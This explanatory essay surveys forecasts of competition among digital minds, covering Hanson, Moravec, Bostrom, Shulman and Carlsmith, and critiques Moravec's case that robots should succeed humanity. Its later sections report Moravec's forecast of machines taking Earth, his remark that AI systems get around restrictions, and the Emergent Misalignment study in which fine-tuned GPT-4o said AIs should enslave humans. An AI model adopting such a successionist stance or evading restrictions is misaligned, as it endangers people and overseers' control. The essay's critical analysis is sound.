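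The model describes colonists spreading between "oases", such as stars, across nearly empty space. A small craft, or seed, lands at an unoccupied oasis and grows into a colony, which then launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. Technology has stopped improving, and nothing travels faster than light. The number of seeds from each colony that survive the flight is

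G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Hanson then asks which combination of waiting time, flight distance, speed and toughness moves a lineage outward fastest while keeping G at 1 or more.

For example, suppose a colony begins with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years. After a century it can launch about 1,000 seeds. One in 1,000 survives the twenty-year flight to an oasis ten light years away, so the lineage advances ten light years every 120 years. A more patient colony waits another ten years, launches twice as many seeds and has two survivors, but its lineage takes 130 years to cover the same distance. After 12,000 years the impatient lineage is 1,000 light years out and the patient one is 77 light years behind, where others have already taken the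 best oases.

In the model, each colony at the very edge has, on average, just one seed that survives to found another, because if more survived, some colonists could leave earlier or fly further and pull ahead. If the risk per light year is constant and only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a flight, doubling the seeds' toughness would raise survival to one in a million. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as much on each tougher seed.

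Colonists at the edge have no reason to save anything for later. Hanson compared them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilization. He thought this might explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and matter. A wave of colonists could have passed long ago, taken whatever supported rapid growth and left the rest. If so, there should be an active frontier far away, and perhaps abandoned mines and launchers closer to us.

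Moravec expected a busy world of thought behind the frontier, while Hanson's model leaves mostly abandoned ground. Hanson moved part of the way towards Moravec in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a later version without equations. If colonists left even a few settlers at scattered oases, the settlers could fill the region again. The race would select only weakly against leaving them, because it would take a tiny fraction of the colonists' resources. Groups might also cooperate along a whole path of colonization, keeping outsiders away and preventing two of their seeds from aiming for the same oasis. Parasites and predators might live off the colonists, but Hanson left them out of the model.

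### Whether the race would happen

Hanson gave his assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. Selection needs varied personalities that stay stable from one generation to the next, many generations, and a lack of central control. Hanson thought a rich and growing society near Earth could at first send stronger forces after colonists who broke its rules, but could no longer catch them once its growth slowed and enough colonists had a head start.

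In a March 1998 mailing-list exchange, Wei Dai suggested that colonists in the same area could enforce property rights on one another. Hanson replied that such rights could only slow colonization, since it already goes as fast as possible without them. Anyone who broke the rules would get ahead, and the effort needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

The number of generations is easier to question. According to *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Hanson's model relies on short hops. A civilization that sends probes over very long distances has few generations for selection to work on. In the earlier example of the two lineages, the faster one would be less than 5 per cent ahead after only five periods.

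Hanson and Moravec also make opposite assumptions about defence. In Hanson's 2008 version, even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, though long-range weapons might still destroy it. An invader must cross light years of space, slow down and fight far from its supplies. Moravec's Exes share one solar system, so an attacker would have much shorter supply lines. Both could be right if Exes eat one another around the sun while colonies at different stars mostly leave one another alone.

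In the talk *Can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of race to colonize space. If the colonists all want resources for some further purpose, burning those resources to expand faster leaves them worse off, so they would all prefer an agreement to slow down. But "locusts" that want only to consume and expand would gain nothing from the agreement. They might burn a galaxy for a 1 per cent gain in speed, which nobody with a use for the galaxy would do. Carlsmith is also wary of friends' confidence that defenders would win wars in space.

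MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that a country or company that reached the solar system's resources first could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone or making its rivals poorer. They favour international agreements well before this becomes possible. Moravec's exile bargain has no rule about who may claim which asteroid, so early emigrants and companies could take the best ones.

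Space may not decide the contest. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks whoever starts the first Dyson swarm, a huge cloud of solar collectors around the sun, is likely to gain a decisive lead unless AI has already decided it. Another asks whether space adds anything to ordinary economic growth, which could let an actor with more than half the world's resources keep pulling ahead. If growth on Earth produces a winner first, Moravec's many independent Exes may never form.

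Researchers have yet to simulate much of Moravec's ecology. *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (2026) simulates agents that spread through the solar system in search of materials and solar power. The agents all have the same goals, do not compete and never become more efficient, so the model can help show where machines might settle but not which kinds would survive.

### Hanson's case for staying on Earth

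Hanson warned in 1994 against banishing uploads to space because he thought groups seldom fight when they share friends, banks and laws. Moravec's bargain removes dangerous beings from Earth, but by cutting all of those ties it also gives them less to lose if Earth is harmed. Hanson's uploads, however, keep human motives and cannot redesign themselves much, so having them live among people is a reasonable way to keep the peace. This would be much riskier with Moravec's ex-humans, who can increase their intelligence without limit.

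Hanson also doubted that uploads would want to go to space. In 1994 he pointed out that colonizing it would seem slower and more forbidding to a fast mind. In *The Age of Em*, the typical em runs a thousand times faster than a person, and Hanson expects this speed to greatly discourage space travel. At that speed, ems have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay, so they crowd into a few dense cities. A radio message that takes twenty minutes to reach an asteroid would seem to them to take two weeks, and a six-month voyage would feel like 500 years.

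An em could avoid the boredom by switching itself off for the journey, but it would still miss what happened at home. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson expects, it would grow 64-fold in six months. A voyage would have to pay extremely well to match an ordinary investment on Earth.

This reluctance might not last long. In the 1998 model, Hanson found that colonists should not leave the solar system in earnest until growth there began to slow, and similar reasoning applies to leaving Earth. Ten years of monthly doubling would multiply the economy by about 10³⁶, far more than one planet could support. Fast ems might therefore stay on Earth for only a few calendar years, which would feel to them like several thousand.

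## Competition that wears away human traits

Moravec's Exes, the former humans and former companies that compete in space, would eventually run out of empty territory. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec wrote that once every asteroid had an owner, a mind could grow peacefully only by doing more with the matter it already held. He compared this to the miniaturization that had made computers a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators. He concluded that people could keep up only by replacing their human traits, one by one, with something more efficient.

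Moravec accepted the loss of human traits through competition. Bostrom later treated it as a possible catastrophe. Hanson kept it out of his forecast, at least for one era, by assuming that nobody could usefully take a mind apart.

### Earning a living in cyberspace

In the essay, most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network, which Moravec called cyberspace. Programs as clever as people live there with transferred human minds, and all trade their work for memory and computing time. Some do the equivalent of manual labour, turning raw matter into more network. Others design better hardware or write programs that a mind can add to itself. Agents find deals for a commission, banks lend memory and computing time, and artists sell work whose appeal nobody can fully explain.

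A transferred human would do badly in this economy because a human mind needs a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane. Another program might have to appear to it as an animal or a demon, and an account as a pile of gold coins. The network would have to compute these pictures, and the human mind would then have to work out the ideas behind them. An AI designed for the network would skip both steps. Moravec compared the human to a diver in a heavy suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

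He expected people to cut their costs in stages:

1. They stop simulating a whole body and its surroundings, along with the parts of the mind that interpret raw sensation. Simpler programs supply only the colours, smells and faces that they would actually have noticed.
2. They are still at a disadvantage, so they buy programs from the AIs to replace some of their inner mental processes.
3. They go on buying until their thinking shows no trace of ever having had a body.

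The resulting mind might be wonderfully clear and have a very broad understanding, but it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

Moravec's own estimates show how strong the pressure might be. He thought a brain would take up 10¹⁵ bits of memory, and a body with its immediate surroundings a thousand times more. Suppose that storing a bare mind costs 1 unit a year. An AI then pays 1 unit, while a human who does the same work pays about 1,000. A human who gets rid of 99 per cent of the body and surroundings still pays about 11 units. If competition has pushed the price of the work down to what the AI needs, the human cannot earn enough to cover even this reduced cost.

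The factor of a thousand is probably too high. Moravec assumed that everyone would have their own surroundings, but neighbours could share a street, and both computing time and memory would cost money. Even a much smaller difference would ruin human workers if wages only just covered an AI's costs. Moravec thought a few people might still make a living from "human-flavored art".

Replacing mental processes with purchased programs resembles the robot surgeon's operation, except that the new programs work differently from the processes they replace. They therefore change the pattern that, by Moravec's own standard, makes someone the same person. By that standard, a person could cease to exist after a series of purchases, even if each one was sensible. Moravec wrote that the result would not be human, but he did not say whether it would still be the same person.

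### Room for 10³⁰ cities

There would be plenty of room in cyberspace. Moravec estimated how many simulated cities the solar system could hold:

- One person with a body and surroundings: 10¹⁵ × 1,000 = 10¹⁸ bits
- A city of a million people: 10¹⁸ × 10⁶ = 10²⁴ bits
- The solar system, with 100 atoms to store each bit: 10⁵⁶ ÷ 100 = 10⁵⁴ bits
- Cities in the solar system: 10⁵⁴ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10³⁰

That is a hundred million times the number of stars in the visible universe, which he put at 10²². He considered the estimate conservative, because a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein suggests that the mass and volume of a single hydrogen atom could hold about a megabyte. Moravec then multiplied by 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies to get 10⁵¹ cities, but the correct answer is 10⁵².

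The sun contains more than 99 per cent of the solar system's matter, so leaving it intact would cut the total at least a hundredfold. Energy sets a tighter limit. If the 10³⁶ inhabitants of the 10³⁰ cities shared the sun's present output of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, each would get less than a billionth of a watt, whereas a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Better hardware would help, and so would running most people very slowly. But Moravec's total counts the minds that the solar system could store, and there might be enough energy to run only a far smaller number. Minds could therefore compete fiercely for computing time even with almost unlimited storage.

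Moravec also expected cyberspace to seem larger as its inhabitants sped up, because their messages would still travel no faster than light. In Hanson's forecast, the same limit leads fast ems to crowd into a few cities. A single mind spread across the solar system would have trouble communicating among its parts, which is a reason to expect many competing minds instead.

### Objections at a NASA workshop

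Moravec discussed the essay at a workshop during the NASA symposium near Cleveland in March 1993. The proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), include notes by Marc Millis of NASA's Lewis Research Center. According to Millis, Moravec assumed that the machines would keep a competitive drive because companies had originally designed them as products to dominate markets.

The audience doubted that such a drive would survive in minds that were beyond human comprehension or practically immortal. Participants also suggested that the machines might become addicted to pleasures they could switch on at will and so lose interest in everyone else. A huge collective mind might get bogged down like a bureaucracy.

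The suggestion about pleasure does little to weaken Moravec's argument. If 99 minds out of 100 retired into bliss, the remaining one could take over whatever they left unused, and its copies would share its ambition. The doubt about immortality is more serious, because competition changes a population only if some minds grow or multiply faster than others, and immortal minds might be content to do neither. Moravec's economy would rule this out, since a mind that stops earning loses its memory, but he simply assumed that such a market would exist.

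Participants also discussed whether the machines would merge into "one giant thought process". Such a merger would end competition between minds, and with it the pressure on transferred humans to give up their traits. Bostrom's later remedy also depends on ending competition at the highest level, but would not require anyone to merge.

Moravec told the workshop that the machines might offer humanity a deal: they would take all of Earth's material, including human bodies, and house everyone in an improved artificial world. He argued that people in such a world would have to shed their senses to compete, and could not remain human. As an alternative, he suggested that pockets of humanity might survive in a universe of machines, like the Muppets in the sketch "Pigs in Space", from which the essay takes its title.

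The essay ends with another way for people to survive. A powerful mind might remember someone from the distant past so exactly that the person lived again inside the memory. Moravec thought our present lives were "almost certainly" memories of this kind. These people would not have to compete, because a mind with more resources would sustain them, though only for as long as it remained interested.

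### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that competition could produce ever more complex and capable minds and still destroy everything people value, though he did not claim that it would. He disputed the belief that evolution tends to improve things because it has led from simple cells to us. Our evolutionary record would look just as good if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, he argued, because observers can exist only where life survived.

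In one of Bostrom's scenarios, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads find it cheaper to buy parts of their thinking than to do it themselves. They rent arithmetic from one company and language from another, and eventually hire a module to run their personal lives. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so everyone has a reason to adopt it. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking gradually lose ground. The final society might be richer and cleverer than any before it, with nobody conscious in it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children.

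In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but lose humour, love, games, art and friendship. They spend their lives on repetitive work that might improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom suggests that many human traits may have evolved as signals, so evolution could remove the traits it produced once those signals are no longer needed. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit because a weak bird could not maintain one, and dancing or wit may serve a similar purpose in people. But uploads can reproduce by copying, so they have no need to attract a mate, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of inferring its qualities from its wit. Some signals also use up resources without producing anything of value, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

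The weakest step in the outsourcing scenario is the assumption that minds can be divided into parts that anyone can sell. Bostrom acknowledged that an arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module, and that both might have to fit the part that makes decisions. The most efficient package might then resemble a whole human mind. He saw no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be efficient only under the constraints of human nerve tissue. *Superintelligence* adds that competition would select for joyful workers if people are most productive when they are joyful and eager, though Bostrom thought nobody knew whether they are.

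Moravec and Bostrom describe nearly the same process but judge it differently, partly because they disagree about consciousness. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec says an ordinary chess program's consciousness is "pure chess". If even a chess program has experiences, no amount of streamlining could leave the universe without experience. Bostrom has no objection to minds made of silicon, but he thinks an intelligent system might feel nothing, and that a world full of such systems would be worthless however much it produced.

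There is good evidence that Bostrom had Moravec's work in mind. He cites *Mind Children* and *Robot* in a note to his conclusion that there might be no niche for human-like minds, and he cites *Mind Children* again at the same point in *Superintelligence*. But in these notes he only refers readers to earlier speculation, including an unpublished manuscript by Alexander Chislenko, and does not say where the idea of outsourcing came from. The 2004 reference list omits *Pigs in Cyberspace*, in which Moravec describes people buying mental processes from AIs.

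### A singleton as the remedy

Bostrom thought it would be nearly impossible to prevent ruthless minds from arising. Some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Even if nobody did at first, new experiences or new combinations of modules could turn a harmless mind into a ruthless one. He proposed changing the rewards instead, for example by taxing outsourcing and using the money to subsidize "eudaemonic" agents, his term for minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies.

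Suppose that every mind costs 10 units a year to run. An outsourcer earns 12 and a mind with hobbies earns 9, so the hobbyists can't cover their costs. A country with two hobbyists for every outsourcer could tax each outsourcer 2 units and give each hobbyist 1. Everyone would then have 10 units, and the population would stay as it was. But a neighbouring country of only untaxed outsourcers would have 2 units left over for every 10 it spent. If it reinvested them, it would be about six times as large after ten years, and could buy up or conquer the country with the tax.

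For this reason Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, an authority with no rivals, could steer evolution for long. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. He warned that trying to create one could produce an oppressive global regime that never ended, and he did not recommend immediate steps towards it.

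A singleton would also have trouble controlling distant colonies. Bostrom suggested giving every colonist a built-in desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to any offspring. Moravec had a similar plan for robot companies, but he expected their laws to matter less once the companies' orphaned research divisions began redesigning themselves. Bostrom's answer was to check each new generation more strictly as technology improved, and to postpone large-scale colonization until the checks were good enough. The singleton could enforce this delay only if it already controlled everyone who might leave.

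*Superintelligence* describes two ways a singleton could emerge from a world of competing powers. One power might make a second great breakthrough, such as a society of emulations inventing a self-improving AI, and use a lead of a few days to overtake the rest. Or the powers might agree on a treaty, but they would need a way to catch cheats, which could be difficult with minds that anyone can edit. An official could order secret work on a weapon, erase the memory of it and then pass a lie-detector test. The powers would also have to divide the gains, and whoever first made an unbreakable commitment could demand nearly everything.

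### Copies that accept deletion

Carl Shulman, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought emulations might solve some of these problems by giving up a different human trait, each individual's wish to stay alive. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he used "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He compared them to social insects in a 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

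A superorganism could save a worker's state when she was rested, alert and at her best, then run a fresh copy from it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. If her average output was half her best, this alone would double it. The superorganism could also try out teaching methods or changes to the brain on thousands of copies, keep the most productive and delete the rest. An emulation that insisted on surviving would cost money to run long after it had stopped being useful. Shulman argued that where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else.

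Shulman expected some people to accept deletion because they already believe that a person survives in a sufficiently similar copy. He cited Parfit for this view, which is also close to Moravec's. Competition among emulations would therefore favour people who share Moravec's view of identity, whether or not it is true.

Laws against this kind of work might not last, because a country that allowed it could grow so fast that others would have to follow or accept its dominance. Such a country might also be more willing to fight. A surprise attack might destroy an enemy completely but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attackers. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but Shulman wrote that for a superorganism it would be no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day, because it could replace the dead as soon as it had new hardware.

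Shulman thought the same loyalty could help rivals keep a treaty. Two governments that distrusted each other could each contribute copies to a joint inspection team, which would examine everything and could send only short public messages. The team would regularly return to a saved state so that it could not retain secrets. Enough such agreements could add up to a singleton and prevent the loss of value that Bostrom feared. They could equally support a permanent tyranny, with one loyal police officer for every resident.

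In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that members of small animal groups and small human organizations share values much more closely than members of large ones, which suggests that values get harder to keep aligned as a group grows. A superorganism that kept resetting its members would also lose much of what they learned on different jobs. Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits, since an emulation could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself.

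Hanson makes a good case that superorganisms would not simply grow until one of them ran the world. Contracts are a weaker answer to Shulman's example of the two powers at war, because rival states have no court above them to enforce an agreement.

Shulman cites Moravec only once, listing *Robot* among works suggesting that rapidly multiplying minds could cause human extinction "if not carefully controlled". Moravec expected humanity to give way to machines, but he recommended accepting this in the end. The citation shows that Shulman knew of the forecast, but it doesn't show that he took the idea of superorganisms from it.

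### Why Hanson's ems stay human

In *The Age of Em*, wages are close to subsistence and clans compete hard, yet the workers still fall in love, practise religion and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. These human traits survive the competition because Hanson allows only small tweaks to a copied brain, so an employer who wants an em lawyer's judgement also has to run the rest of her mind, including her taste in music.

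Competition in Hanson's scenario therefore mostly selects among whole people. It favours workaholics, who might work twelve hours of every subjective day, and people who are calm, conscientious and married. Some ems might suppress their interest in sex, which they no longer need for reproduction, but Hanson expects demand for sex and romance to continue. This loss is much milder than the one Bostrom describes, though it comes from the same pressure. Hanson also writes that future individuals "must return to being adaptive and poor".

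His assumption about tweaks only postpones the problem, because the em era would be so short, and it protects only minds copied from people. The AI systems of 2026 did not come from brain scans, so they have no simulated body to maintain and no human mind for competition to wear away. If transferred humans ever join these systems in the labour market, they will have higher running costs than the competitors already there, as Moravec described.

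### Whether human values need human workers

Everyone in Moravec's cyberspace lives by selling their work, so anyone who cannot compete has to change or disappear. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete*, Carlsmith separates the question of whether people can compete as workers from the question of whether they can still obtain resources. He thinks human workers will certainly lose to AI in the long run. But parents who hire a security guard for their children do not need to be good at fighting. Similarly, if AIs worked reliably for people, they could earn resources and hand them over for people to spend on whatever they valued. People in Moravec's cyberspace could then live on their AIs' earnings without having to compete themselves.

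Living as a human need not ruin such an owner. Suppose two owners each start with 20,000 units of wealth, which earns 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 1,000 units a year on a simulated body, a home and some friends. After fifty years the second owner has about half as much as the first, and that ratio hardly falls afterwards, because 1,000 units is now a trivial part of their wealth. If the second owner instead spends 5 per cent of their wealth every year, they have only a tenth as much as the first after fifty years, and the ratio keeps falling. People with modest, fixed needs could therefore remain human indefinitely while others grew as fast as possible.

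This depends on secure property and loyal AIs, and people who start with little wealth would still be in the position Moravec described. Bostrom had considered a version of the argument in 2004 and given reasons to doubt it. The most efficient minds might steal from the others or bend the law in their favour, and they would reach unclaimed resources first. The owners' descendants might also stop caring about human life.

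Carlsmith uses Christiano's term, the "strategy-stealing assumption", for the general claim behind the argument. Under this assumption, someone who wants a happy world can gather resources in the same way as a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, and the two need to differ only in how they finally use them. Good values would then have no built-in disadvantage.

Carlsmith doubts that this always holds. Someone who refuses to lie or exploit others cannot copy every successful strategy, and someone who protects fragile human bodies has an extra weakness to defend. Making sure that one's successors keep the same values also takes effort, which he says a competitor can avoid by not caring what their "mind children" value. The phrase was Moravec's, but Minsky had adopted it by 1994, so Carlsmith's use of it is weak evidence that Moravec influenced him directly. The example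 does fit Moravec, who expected his own descendants to change beyond recognition and did not propose to stop them.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced AIs could agree to avoid races that leave all of them worse off. Since his "locusts" would gain nothing from an agreement, he thinks someone would have to prevent their creation or keep them from growing. He finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. An authority strong enough to do this might also end all experiment and growth, or turn totalitarian.

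Carlsmith suggests that a world of unrestrained competition might also be less bleak than Bostrom feared. Its competitors would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight wars. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, such a world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be as varied as an ecosystem, because no single strategy has to win everywhere. A shark, for example, beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Carlsmith is less hopeful that this world would contain much pleasure, and he expects strong agents to cooperate with one another but not to be kind to the weak. He concludes that the best futures would still require a good deal of restraint on competition.

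Others have examined the same question without settling it. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses competition between digital minds as one route to a future that nobody deliberately chose, and considers whether the agricultural revolution was an earlier case. The 2026 talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* starts from Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which predicts that AIs able to multiply very quickly could compete until they had lost all their values. Carlsmith criticizes that essay for not adequately separating races that every competitor would like to stop from contests in which good values are at a real disadvantage. The talk says that people have "no real clue" what a world of many AIs would be like. No experiment or simulation comes close to testing Moravec's version, in which minds can buy and sell their own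 parts, so the case for it still rests on analogies with markets and evolution.

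## Whether robots would be worthy heirs

In Moravec's forecast, the minds that win the competition in space keep almost nothing of human life. He accepted this because he regarded them as humanity's children. In *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

### The argument in four steps

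Moravec made the first half of the argument in *Mind Children*, and his synopsis of *Robot* states the rest most plainly:

1. Culture has overtaken genes as the carrier of what people inherit. Our distant ancestors owed almost everything to their genes, but we also depend on a huge and growing body of information in nervous systems, libraries and computers.
2. Robots will be able to carry that culture without us. Once they can maintain, copy and improve themselves, our DNA "will find itself out of a job".
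3. This makes the robots our offspring, "ourselves in more potent form".
4. Parents help their children and eventually make way for them, so we should give the robots every advantage and then bow out.

Moravec calls the second step a genetic takeover, a phrase he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals. In that theory, some crystals came to use carbon molecules as tools, until the molecules could copy themselves without the clay. Moravec thought culture was now displacing DNA in the same way. *Human Culture* (1989), his chapter in a volume on artificial life, is also about this takeover.

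The first two steps are predictions that could come true without making the fourth step right. Nobody lost anything when carbon replaced clay crystals, because the crystals had no interests, but people do have interests, and a competitor's success is no reason for them to help it.

Much therefore depends on the third step. Suppose visitors from another star copied every library on Earth, learned all our music and mathematics, and then took the planet. They would carry on human culture, but few people would call them our children or feel bound to help them. Moravec could answer that we build robots and did not build the visitors, but we also build missiles and don't regard them as heirs. Parents want their children to do well partly out of love and partly because they expect the children to care about some of the same things, and robots would need a similar claim on us.

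Moravec was also inconsistent about whether people have a choice. *Mind Children* ends with Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker and adds that people can now see well enough to guide the watchmaker's hand. But when the science-fiction writer Platt (1995) asked Moravec about his influence for *Superhumanism*, a *Wired* profile, he said that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". If people can influence what happens, they could choose a future that includes them, and Moravec has to explain why his is better. If they can't, helping the machines makes little difference. He might reply that the machines are coming anyway but people can still affect what they are like. In that case, it would be sensible to find out what the machines are like before promising them every advantage.

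### From "built by us" to "shares our values"

Moravec expected the machines to resemble us because they would learn from us. He told Platt that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". Platt took this to mean that even much cleverer machines should keep many human priorities, since they would develop from our first programs as a child grows from its parents' DNA.

A human child learns from its parents, but it also has the same kind of brain, feels hunger and pain, and depends on other people for years. Robots would have only what they learned from people, and they could learn it without adopting people's aims, as a confidence trickster does when he learns what his victims value.

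Moravec's robots, like his robot companies, keep ability and goals in separate programs. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) explains that conditioning modules define what a robot likes and dislikes. One might mark collisions as bad, and another might mark fast work as good. An owner could slowly teach a robot new tasks by saying "good!" and "bad!", as trainers teach circus animals. In *Mind Children*, a large robot receives a pain signal whenever it detects a person, so it becomes shy and is less likely to hurt anyone. If it received a pleasure signal instead, the same robot would seek people out and navigate just as well.

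The general claim, which Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis, is that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. Moravec never denied this, and he assumed it in his plans for robot companies, which include built-in laws that machines would not need if they inherited good values automatically.

The laws also do not cover the machines that Moravec expected to inherit the future. In his synopsis of *Robot*, he contrasts the "tame" superintelligences of the pension period, to which the laws apply, with "wild" ones beyond human constraints, "to whom the future belongs". He therefore gave the least reason to expect human values in the machines that would succeed humans.

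Moravec now accepts that people may not be able to write the motives even of tame machines. In the 2026 interview that Huxiu retells, he says he pictured the handover to machines as one from parents to children when he thought people would decide and code every detail of a machine's motives. Neural networks develop from data, and nobody writes their motives directly. He has noticed that these systems get around restrictions, and he doubts that restrictions will work very well. He still concludes that people will have to make way for the machines, although he has lost one of his main reasons for welcoming it.

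Language models carry human culture, perhaps more literally than Moravec's robots would have, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But this does not determine what they will aim for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared.

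Both versions of the model had learned from the same human writing, but a small amount of extra training changed how one of them behaved. Human writing describes cruelty as well as kindness, so a model that learns from it can imitate either. The original model's good behaviour on these questions gives some hope, but its developers had already trained it to be helpful and harmless, so that behaviour did not come from human culture alone.

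### Whether decency and memory would protect people

Moravec also thought robots would benefit from behaving decently. He told Platt that machines in space would seldom go to war because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". This is a good reason for rivals of similar strength to leave each other alone, but people would be far weaker than the machines, and attacking them would take very little energy.

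Moravec expected the machines to come back for Earth, so he did not claim that such restraint would save humanity. He told Platt that he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless" because people would not understand what was happening to them. Their confusion might make the takeover swift, but people can suffer without understanding the cause. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list on the website of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, asks what would make the transition painless instead of "predatory, chaotic, or indifferent". Moravec had given Platt no mechanism for this beyond the machines' superiority.

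Moravec's last reassurance, that the machines would remember people as their ancestors, offers little more protection. He compared their interest in us to our interest in the origins of life on Earth, but biologists who study those origins do not set aside large areas of land for microbes.

Moravec also repeated his forecast that the machines would bring people back in simulation, and added with amusement that they could use data compression to remove anything unimportant. Simulated people might have good lives, if they had experiences at all. But an accurate simulation of history would have to include the wars and plagues, and the people in it would have no say in the matter.

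### What reviewers and critics rejected

In *No Loyalty to DNA*, his review for The New Yorker, the poet and novelist Leithauser (1989) called *Mind Children* "a tonic book, thought-provoking on every page". He was impressed by Moravec's frankness about how hard it is to make a robot see and move, and thought it earned the wilder predictions a hearing. Rasmus recommended the book as mental preparation for combining people with their technology. Vinge told Platt that Moravec was beyond the wildest extremes of the other technological optimists, and quickly added that he meant this as praise.

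Leithauser also thought Moravec had neglected the darker moral and psychological side of his forecast. Moravec first put "pain" and "pleasure" in quotation marks when describing a robot's signals, then dropped the marks and wrote as if the robot felt them. In doing so, he skipped the question of whether a machine can do everything a mind does.

Leithauser's deeper worry was about death. He suggested that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that humanity might become extinct on the day people made themselves immortal. In his view, art depends on mortality too, because modern readers understand *Gilgamesh* partly by sharing its characters' helplessness before death. If he is right, machines could preserve every poem and still lose much of what the poems mean to us. That would weaken the claim that machines would carry on our culture, though people who expect an afterlife are also moved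 by *Gilgamesh*.

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become a fierce critic of AI research, rejected this approval outright. According to Platt, he considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison is unfair, since Moravec never urged anyone to harm people. Weizenbaum made a better argument in a public debate in Germany when, as Moravec recalls in Huxiu's account, he said that the forecast amounted to the genocide of biological humans. Moravec remembers thinking that no species lasts forever. That is true, but it doesn't answer Weizenbaum's objection, just as the fact that everyone eventually dies doesn't excuse murder.

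Moravec told Platt that he didn't consider humanity's disappearance "a demise," because robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The comparison leaves out what causes the deaths. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, but in Moravec's forecast humanity disappears because the machines want its planet.

Platt asked about people who did not want this kind of progress. Moravec replied that "they'll get used to it" and that they would be astonishingly rich. He added that nobody would be forced, since people would choose to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that talked and seemed to understand them. But somebody who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to the end of the species, and people who never bought one would face the same result. Penrose, in the review that disputed Moravec's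 account of consciousness, twice called some of Moravec's ideas "horrific". Another reviewer, Poovan Murugesan, accused Moravec of "irresponsible optimism".

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objected to an earlier step in Moravec's argument, the assumption that a mind is information that can leave its body and remain the same. She begins *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with his robot surgeon, a scene that struck her as a nightmare. She then traces the assumption through the history of cybernetics and argues that information always exists in some physical form, which affects what it is. She did not object to close ties between people and machines, and hoped for a version of the posthuman that accepted the body and its limits.

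Hayles's argument is strong against the belief that culture could pass into machines unchanged. A robot with no hunger or childhood would probably understand a lullaby differently. But a robot also has a body, and Moravec, a roboticist, expected intelligence to grow out of seeing and moving. Her objection applies better to the minds of pure computation that he expected to follow the robots than to the robots themselves.

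Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the forecast much more seriously as a prediction. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in 2000, he quoted a passage from Moravec's *Robot* about how placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all of South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the Americas. Moravec used this to explain what superior robots would do to people in an unrestricted market. The comparison horrified Joy, who thought it far more likely that the robots "would in no sense be our children". It also makes it hard to see the robots as our heirs, since the marsupials were not the parents of the mammals that replaced them.

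Joy wanted people to give up certain lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Moravec's argument about rival countries is an objection to this, but Joy hoped for agreements with inspections, like those for biological weapons. Joy rejected Moravec's approval of the outcome but did not deny the prediction, and much of the later writing on AI risk takes the same position.

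### Successionism from 2023 to 2026

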